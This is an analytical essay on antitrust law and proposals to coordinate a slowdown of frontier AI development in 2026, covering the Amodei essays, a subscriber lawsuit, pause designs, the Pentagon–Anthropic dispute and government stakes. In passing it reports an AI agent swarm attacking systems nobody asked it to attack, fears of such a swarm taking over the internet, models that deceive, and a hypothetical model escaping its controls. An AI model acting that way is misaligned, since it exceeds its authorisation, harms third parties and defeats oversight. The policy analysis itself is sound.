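In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and elsewhere. The Criminal Law Library Blog points out that they did not call for a halt to research.

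Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

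Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He knew the second step could break antitrust law, so he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

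Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation within days. On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported that week in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

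On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development, largely through the public exchange of 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

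On 29 September the president and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president presented it as a sign that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

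The companies did not get their exemption, despite the accord. They asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline suggests that the administration thought they wanted to keep competitors out.

By 30 November Amodei was asking mainly for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a complete pause but outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. On the same day Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for a global pact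 to keep humans in control. Two days later, VandeHei and Allen (2026) observed in *AI leaders beg* that no new law had followed in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay.

### Why courts condemn agreements to limit output

A plaintiff under section 1 of the Sherman Act must first prove an agreement. Companies that merely watch one another and behave alike do not break the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused the regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the complaint described parallel behaviour and gave too little reason to infer an agreement.

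The claim that the companies agreed to slow down looks like the weakest part of the subscribers' lawsuit. Four executives publicly favored the idea, but their reported statements did not specify how much anyone would slow, when, or who would check. Amodei also wrote that the companies needed the government's permission first, which suggests that they had not yet agreed. But competitors can reach an agreement without writing it down, and Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption might help the plaintiffs. Such a lawsuit usually takes several months to reach a first ruling on whether the complaint is adequate. If the judge lets it continue, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' private messages, which would be far better evidence than their public posts.

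If there is an agreement, the court has to choose how to judge it. Most agreements fall under the rule of reason, under which judges weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se* (in themselves) and do not consider any justification. These usually include agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output.

Fixing output is close to fixing prices. If every baker in a town agrees to bake a third less bread, the price rises even though nobody has mentioned it. The Supreme Court explained in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that it condemns such agreements without a full inquiry because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". A long trial would nearly always end in the same result, and with a clear ban companies also know in advance what they may not do. Judges will sometimes condemn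 a harmless agreement under this rule, and they accept that for the sake of certainty.

The *NCAA* case also contains the best argument for the AI companies. The defendant, an association of universities, limited how many of its members' football games could appear on television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because teams cannot play football unless they agree on some rules. It considered the association's reasons but ruled against it. AI companies could argue that courts should hear their reasons too, because courts have no experience with safety pauses. But they cannot easily argue that their product requires an agreement, since they have sold competing models without one for years.

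The subscribers' theory of harm is simple, although the amount would be hard to prove. Suppose 50 million people subscribe, a new model would be worth $2 a month more to each of them, and an agreement delays it by three months. Together they lose 50 million × $2 × 3 = $300 million. Antitrust law triples the damages, so the companies would owe $900 million.

### Why safety failed as a defence in 1978

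The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against one another on price. It argued that engineers who competed this way would cut corners and endanger the public with unsafe buildings and bridges. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule for the economy, so judges may ask only whether an agreement helps or harms competition, not whether an industry would be better off with less of it. It did not say that safety was unimportant or that the engineers were lying. A defendant can still show that an agreement makes a market work better, for instance by setting a technical standard that lets customers compare products. But the companies' main argument for a slowdown is that competition itself makes AI dangerous, and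 the engineers lost with almost the same argument.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly fall on people who never bought the product. The difference is real, since clients can sue a careless engineer, but a company could not compensate the victims of a disaster whose damages exceeded its assets. However, people who drive over a badly built bridge aren't the engineer's customers either, and the Court knew that in 1978, so a company's lawyers would have little reason to expect a different result for AI.

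### Four versions of a pause

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme for a pause. Under their scheme, each frontier model is tested for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and publishes no related research. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Researchers then study the danger and develop safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

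The scheme comes in four versions, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, assesses the antitrust risk of each:

| Version | What the developers promise | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Common auditor | Each promises the auditor to pause if its own model or a competitor's fails | Uncertain |
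| Pausing agreement | They promise one another to test, report failures and pause | High; a court might condemn it per se |
| Legal requirement | Nothing beyond obeying the law | None |

The common auditor is a clever compromise because each developer signs with the auditor rather than with a competitor. Felstead thinks the companies could reasonably argue for the rule of reason if the tests are objective and the auditor has no discretion. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Courts have also found conspiracies among competitors who each signed with the same partner, as several book publishers did with Apple over the price of electronic books.

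The safest version legally is also the least likely to work. Suppose two developers have these yearly profits, in billions of dollars:

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
| **A continues** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

Each developer earns more by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and earn $8 billion instead of the $10 billion each would earn if both paused. With a $5 billion penalty for breaking the pause, continuing would earn a developer $9 billion instead of $14 billion if the other paused, and $3 billion instead of $8 billion if the other continued, so both would do better to pause. But a contract with a penalty is also excellent evidence of an agreement. Felstead makes the same point about commitments, notification and verification, which all make a pause more reliable and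 easier to prosecute.

The numbers in the table could equally describe two companies that want to keep their prices high, so an outsider who saw only the contract might be unable to tell a safety pause from a cartel. In 1897, Germany's highest court enforced the promises that cartel members had made to each other, which made cartels more stable. American courts refuse to enforce such promises for that reason.

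Companies sometimes slow down even when their competitors do not, and they can do so lawfully. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic recently postponed some releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. But six weeks is short, and a company can accept such a delay more easily while it leads. Anthropic has warned that a pause by one developer would mostly change which company was in front.

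### Lawful ways to cooperate

Much safety work needs no special permission. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and a court would probably approve of most joint testing and reporting of incidents. In Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer at the firm V&E argues that the companies have more room to work together than the debate about a waiver suggests. Limits on training and release are much harder to arrange:

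| Route | Could it cover an agreed pause? | Would it stop private lawsuits? |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | Perhaps | No |
| Business review letter | Perhaps, for one particular plan | No |
| Law on joint research | Not without an amendment | No, but it can limit damages |
| Defense Production Act | Doubtful | It provides a defence |
| Exemption for sharing information | No | Yes, for the sharing |
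| Binding safety statute | Yes | Yes, for what the law requires |

From 2000 to 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation among competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones", which covered most joint projects whose participants together had no more than 20 per cent of the market. Joint research could also qualify if at least three independent competitors were doing similar work. Neither rule would have protected a pause by the leading AI companies, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have far more than 20 per cent of the market, and a pause that includes every frontier developer leaves no independent competitor.

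The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked the public what new guidelines should contain, and several responses urged the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. Ferguson's record suggests that he might accept guidance even though he distrusts an exemption.

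In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter would suit a common auditor well, because officials could examine the contracts before anyone signed them. But neither a letter nor a guideline binds a court. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue, and the next administration can take a different position.

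The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more firmly. It requires courts to use the rule of reason, and participants who notify the government in advance pay only actual damages if they lose. In the example of the delayed model, they would owe $300 million instead of $900 million. But the law does not protect agreements that restrict what a participant sells. Felstead suggests that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, end on a fixed date and remain open to review.

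The Defense Production Act of 1950, a less familiar route, allows the president to bring companies together in voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Participants gain a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under such an agreement. The attorney general must first find that an arrangement less harmful to competition would not achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used this power to coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. These agreements normally help to produce more of something scarce. Officials would therefore have to explain how slowing AI development serves national defence, and an administration that wants to outpace China is unlikely to make that argument.

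Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. A 2015 law exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar rule for dangers from frontier models. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that in July Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption for sharing threat information. Such a law would let one developer warn the others that its model had escaped its controls, but it would not let them all agree to stop training. Even a narrow exemption has opponents, including Senator Josh Hawley, who said "there is no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies.

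A binding safety statute avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. They may also campaign for it together, since the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since a 1961 case in which railways had campaigned for laws that would hurt their trucking competitors. Amodei's second essay therefore carries much less legal risk than his first. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress.

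The White House accord's promises about audits and board oversight do not limit output, so they are probably lawful even without an exemption. But the companies could not safely rely on the president's signature if they added a pause to the accord. In 1940 the Supreme Court refused to excuse oil companies that claimed federal officials had encouraged their scheme to raise petrol prices. Only Congress can create an exemption or give officials the power to grant one.

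### What the companies and their critics want

Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have such behaviour to study, and he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He also argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase is relevant to antitrust law, since cartels exist to protect their members' commercial advantage.

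Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf criticizes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to their supervisors, he argues, because the government can punish them, while an evaluator invited by a company can only publish a report.

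Safety advocates outside the companies mostly want public rules as well. The AI Futures Project defines pacing as controlling when AI above a certain capability level may be developed within a country or internationally. A government could do this without an agreement among companies.

The anti-monopoly movement is suspicious of cooperation but not completely opposed to it. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) of the Open Markets Institute call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they still want to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

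The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to a group of antitrust experts and published their anonymous answers in *AI &amp; Antitrust* (2026). Almost all opposed a congressional exemption, though many wanted guidance or business review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards and calling them safety measures. Another warned that if officials excuse an agreement on safety grounds, they will soon hear similar arguments for every other social goal. A third thought the major developers had already shown that they would not put safety first, and preferred regulation in advance.

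David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects even to regulation. He called Amodei's second plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford its fixed costs and small ones cannot. If compliance costs $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay about 0.03 per cent of its $65 billion revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would pay half of its revenue. But a law can spare small companies its strictest duties, as California's SB 53 does. Sacks's criticism is therefore fairly weak against a law with a sensible threshold, though strong against a badly drafted one. A threshold has a drawback, because a small company can also release a dangerous model.

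### Does competition make AI more dangerous?

Anti-monopoly law disperses power, and the companies' argument implies this could make a disaster more likely. In a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, several teams race to build powerful AI, and each can save time by neglecting safety. The danger can grow with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It also grows when the teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that sees it is slightly behind takes more risks. If this is right, reports of a competitor's breakthrough could speed up the race a safety agreement is supposed to slow. The model is only theoretical and assumes the first team to finish wins everything.

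Competition can also improve safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies soon became more interested in the same practices. The subscribers' lawyers similarly argue that a competitive market rewards responsible companies. A common standard might weaken this effect, because a company that meets the standard gains less by exceeding it. But customers and recruits can reward only the practices they can see, and much of the danger now comes from models that companies never release.

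Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on what it limits. Suppose a follower is three months behind. If every developer has to wait at a certain level of capability until it can prove its safeguards, the follower catches up while the leader waits. If every developer must work at half speed, the follower may need six months to reach the leader's present position instead of three, but the gap in capability does not grow. An agreement written by the leaders could also require tests or equipment that only they have. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted that opponents would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to secure its dominance.

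One of Amodei's proposals might restrain a dominant developer. He suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. This rule would apply to internal deployment, which antitrust law hardly regulates, so it would cover even Alder, the hypothetical developer that keeps its best model for research. If Alder could otherwise produce a new generation every 120 days, a 60-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 180 days and cut its pace by a third. The effect would be smaller if Alder kept working with its older models during the wait. Officials would need inspectors inside the company to know which model its researchers were using.

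The best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind American models, so a three-month pause that applied only to American companies could end their lead in released models, though not necessarily in unreleased ones. Anthropic has accepted that a useful pause would have to include companies in several countries.

### A public rule or a private cartel

Walter Eucken and Franz Böhm died long before anyone proposed slowing down AI, so their likely view has to be inferred from their principles. They would probably have rejected a private agreement among the leading developers, even a well-intentioned one, because Böhm denied that private contracts could override the competitive order. A few executives who decided how fast a technology may advance would exercise power over everyone else without being accountable for it.

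A waiver would not solve this problem, because the state would then protect an agreement the companies had written. Weimar Germany supervised its cartels in roughly this way, and its Cartel Court gradually came to defend them. The White House accord looks somewhat better because it does not restrict output. But Eucken wanted general rules that applied to everyone, and the accord consists of promises that six companies negotiated with a president whose favour they need.

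Eucken could more easily have accepted a statute that required every developer above a certain size to test its models and wait before using them for further research. Such a rule would limit how companies compete without letting them decide who may compete, much as a building code does. He would have wanted an independent office to apply it and would have looked closely at whether newcomers could meet its terms. American anti-monopoly thinkers could support the same rule for similar reasons. It would also answer the objection from 1978, because Congress, unlike judges and engineers, may decide that an industry needs less competition.

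This solution depends on a legislature willing to act, and Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026. If the danger grew quickly in the meantime, a temporary agreement under public control might be better than nothing. Officials would have to call the meetings, publish the terms, admit smaller developers and end the agreement on a fixed date. Even then, the companies would know far more about their models than the officials, and could use that knowledge to shape the rules in their favour.

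## Governments as regulators, customers and possible owners of AI developers

Walter Eucken's theory requires a state that can refuse favours to industry, and American anti-monopoly law requires prosecutors who will sue powerful companies. In 2026 the US government did little to regulate the leading AI developers. It bought their products, signed the White House accord with six of them and considered becoming a shareholder. It also tried to exclude one of them from all government work.

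### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. Anthropic allowed military uses including foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited two, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

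The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) recounts how these two limits led to a lawsuit. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do.

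On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. His threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and indispensable.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, emailed Dario Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

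### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a military system. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures with a preliminary order in the spring and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

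The second statute, from 2018, has a broader definition, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under it. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the designation would have judges managing military technology during a war. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), but that worry applies to every developer's models.

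The court ruled for the government on 25 September by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority thought a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions indefinitely. The majority also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions, and had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. The ruling kept Claude out of the Pentagon's systems, while Lin's decision still protected Anthropic's other business.

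Judge Karen Henderson dissented. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She thought Congress had meant to stop people who deceive the government, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could let officials use the statute to coerce suppliers.

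On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those that have shown no hostility. The full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks it will probably rehear this case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

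### Discipline or punishment

The dispute can reassure people who fear that AI developers are already too strong to govern. Within three days of the ultimatum, the government ordered all its agencies to drop one of the world's leading developers, and the company could only appeal to the courts. According to the company's own evidence, it stood to lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 without Lin's order.

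The government's demand also had a democratic justification, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's managers. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier the military depends on should not keep control over lawful military uses.

The same events can also alarm people who fear the state. Anthropic's two limits concerned surveillance of citizens and the use of force without human soldiers, both of which a would-be dictator would want. A supplier that refuses certain uses may help stop a coup, as reluctant soldiers and officials have in the past. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

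The evidence about motive favours the second interpretation. A government that feared sabotage by a company would be unlikely to have threatened to force that company to keep supplying it, or to have told it the day after the designation that a new contract was close. Eucken would also have objected to the method, because Hegseth used a broad discretionary power against one named company. Congress could instead have passed a general rule on which limits any military supplier may impose. But the first interpretation is right about the government's strength.

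Neither interpretation is much help in understanding a dominant developer, because the Pentagon had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Anthropic therefore had little private power over this customer. If it had been the only capable developer, Hegseth would have had to accept its limits or use the law to take control of its models. Even with competitors available, White House officials still met Amodei in April to discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had begun to use it, according to news reports.

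A government with only one supplier may be unable to enforce even a fair rule against it, while a government with several can punish one of them, fairly or unfairly, and still do its work. Courts rarely consider this reason to preserve competition when they decide antitrust cases.

### Government shareholdings and public ownership

A few months after the ban, President Trump was interested in the government owning part of the AI industry. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that in June he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take shares. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a Public Wealth Fund. Anthropic did not take part. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders also wanted public stakes and would go further than the OpenAI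 plan.

Sam Altman then suggested that every leading AI company give 5 per cent of its shares to American public funds, according to a Financial Times report cited by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. The public would own $50 billion of a company worth $1 trillion, and would gain as the company grew. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of such deals overlook their "civic dividends". If AI moved most income from workers to the owners of AI companies, public shares could matter a great deal because they would give citizens a claim on that income.

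A government that owned shares in AI developers would have a conflict of interest, because it also regulates them. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict too, in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Suppose a public fund owns 5 per cent of several leading developers. If a new access rule let a newcomer take $200 billion of their value, the fund would lose $10 billion. Corporate tax also gives the government an interest in high profits, but it collects that tax from the newcomer as well. Shares in the current leaders would give it a reason to protect them from the newcomer.

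The government already has this conflict in the chip industry. It bought about a tenth of Intel in August 2025, and the FTC later cleared Nvidia's investment in Intel without explaining why. There is no evidence that the government's shares influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot rule it out.

The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (November 2026) called government stakes in AI companies "fundamentally unworkable". That verdict is reasonable if the aim is to restrain a dominant developer, because a 5 per cent stake is too small to control a company but large enough to give officials an interest in its success. It is too strong if the only aim is to share the profits, since a fund could hold non-voting shares and pay out the dividends.

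Henry Simons and Eucken disagreed about full public ownership. Simons preferred it for unavoidable monopolies such as railways because he expected regulators to fail, while Eucken feared a state that profited from a business it supervised. A 5 per cent government stake in an AI developer raises both concerns, because private managers still run the company under regulation and the state that regulates it shares in the profits.

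Public ownership, Simons's solution, would at least put someone accountable to voters in charge. But a government that owned the best AI model could use it to watch or control citizens, whereas a state railway that misuses its power mainly overcharges passengers. Under public ownership, Hegseth could have removed Anthropic's two limits by issuing a memo. Eucken's fear is therefore the more serious one for AI, unless a legislature and courts can supervise the public owner more closely than they now supervise the Pentagon.

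### Lobbying, election spending and Anthropic's bill

AI developers also try to influence the government that regulates them. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta spent about $26 million. Even more money goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, had raised $125 million by the start of 2026, much of it from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

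These donors disagree about regulation, so they check one another to some extent, as the big retailers and banks did in 2010. But most people on both sides have a financial interest in AI, and both sides could spend much more. By August 2026, for example, Anthropic was earning $20 million about every three hours.

Anthropic also wrote a federal AI bill and circulated it confidentially in Congress until Politico published it in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on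 state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The bill's most important weakness is that officials would have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, but under this bill officials would have to show that a model was dangerous, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. By the time a danger is imminent, a court may not have time to hear the case. A bill that overrode California's SB 53 could also remove reporting duties that help officials find such evidence.

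Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon is a reasonable argument for involving a court. If an official could block a model on his own authority, he could use a safety law to punish a company that had annoyed the president. A better compromise might let a regulator delay a model for a few weeks on reasonable suspicion and require a judge's approval for anything longer. The regulator could then act quickly but not shut down a company without giving reasons.

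### The race with China

The *national champion* argument is that a country should protect its strongest company because restraining it at home helps rivals abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, prepared to use this argument at a Senate hearing in 2018. A photographer captured his notes, which show that if senators asked about a break-up, he planned to answer that it would strengthen Chinese companies. AT&T benefited from similar reasoning during the Cold War.

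The argument is stronger for AI than it was for social networks, because AI affects military power and China's best open-weight model is only about three months behind. Suppose rules slowed all American developers by 10 per cent while Chinese developers kept their pace. The American lead would shrink from 3 months to 1.8 after a year and disappear after 30 months. If Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer.

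However, most anti-monopoly rules would not slow research in this way. A duty to treat customers equally barely affects how fast a developer can train its next model. Separating cloud companies from model developers could slow research more, at least for a while. The evidence on break-ups is mixed, since the 1984 division of AT&T helped American inventors but also foreign manufacturers. The national champion argument therefore justifies examining each remedy's effect on research, but not exempting a company from the law.

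Protecting a champion would also make the company harder to restrain later. The government could instead compete in the race without favouring one domestic company, for example by restricting exports of advanced chips or building computing capacity that many developers can use. Hegseth's ban also makes the argument less convincing when it comes from the government, because officials who tell antitrust enforcers that America needs its leading developers cannot easily explain why they tried to bar military contractors from dealing with one of them.

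### National law and global companies

A country can apply its competition law to conduct abroad. In the Alcoa case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand also ruled on a cartel of aluminium producers organised through a Swiss company. He held that American law covers foreign agreements that are intended to affect imports into the United States and do affect them. European courts now accept a similar principle.

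Whether a country can enforce its judgment against a foreign company depends on what the company has or wants there. In 2001 the European Commission stopped General Electric from buying Honeywell, although both were American and the US Justice Department had accepted the deal. The companies gave up the deal because they were unwilling to lose the European market. European officials could put similar pressure on an AI developer that sold its models in Europe. They would have much less influence over one that kept its best model for internal use and earned its money elsewhere.

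The company's home government can also interfere. After the Commission fined Google over its advertising technology in September 2025, Trump threatened to retaliate with tariffs. A smaller country that tried to restrain an American developer would risk its exports as well as its access to the developer's models.

The leading developers have their headquarters and much of their staff in the United States, so only the American government could realistically split one up or inspect its internal models. Other countries can set conditions for entering their markets, and a few control essential supplies. The Netherlands, for example, can decide where ASML sells its chip-making machines. Restricting these sales would affect every company that buys advanced chips, so it is a poor way to restrain one developer.

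The developers could also move some of their work abroad. Model files and researchers can easily cross a border, but a large data centre would take years to replace, so a government that wanted lasting control would do better to regulate data centres than model files.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Without strong public rules, developers have written their own. Hans Großmann-Doerth, who signed the ordoliberal manifesto of 1936 with Eucken and Franz Böhm, had described a similar development in a 1933 lecture in Freiburg. Businesses had replaced much of ordinary contract law with standard terms. He accepted that commerce sometimes needs rules the state has not provided, but he wanted the state to check the terms because whoever writes them can shift the risks to the other side.

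The Pentagon dispute began with terms of this kind. Trump complained that Anthropic wanted the military to "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Großmann-Doerth's criticism fits this case poorly because he was concerned with customers who had to accept whatever terms they were given, whereas the Pentagon negotiated for months and then went to another supplier. His criticism fits an ordinary business or citizen much better, especially if all the leading developers impose the same terms.

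Anthropic also publishes what it calls a constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values and limits it trains the model to follow. It has more practical effect than most contracts because it influences the model's behaviour in every conversation. It tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who has worked on oversight at Meta, points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose tolerant policies depended on him and did not bind his successors. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has the same weakness, though the essay credits OpenAI for not calling it a constitution.

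Some of the other arrangements give outsiders a little more control:

| Rule | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution; OpenAI's Model Spec | The company | Only the company |
| Limits on use in a customer's contract | The company and the customer together | Either side, in court |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Usually the trustees with the board or shareholders; a large enough majority of shareholders can act alone | The trustees, by choosing directors |
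| A public-benefit charter | The board and shareholders | Shareholders with a large enough holding |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic who are eventually supposed to choose most of its directors. This could be a real check on managers. But when Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust is therefore weakest when nearly all the shareholders want something the trustees oppose, such as releasing a profitable but dangerous model.

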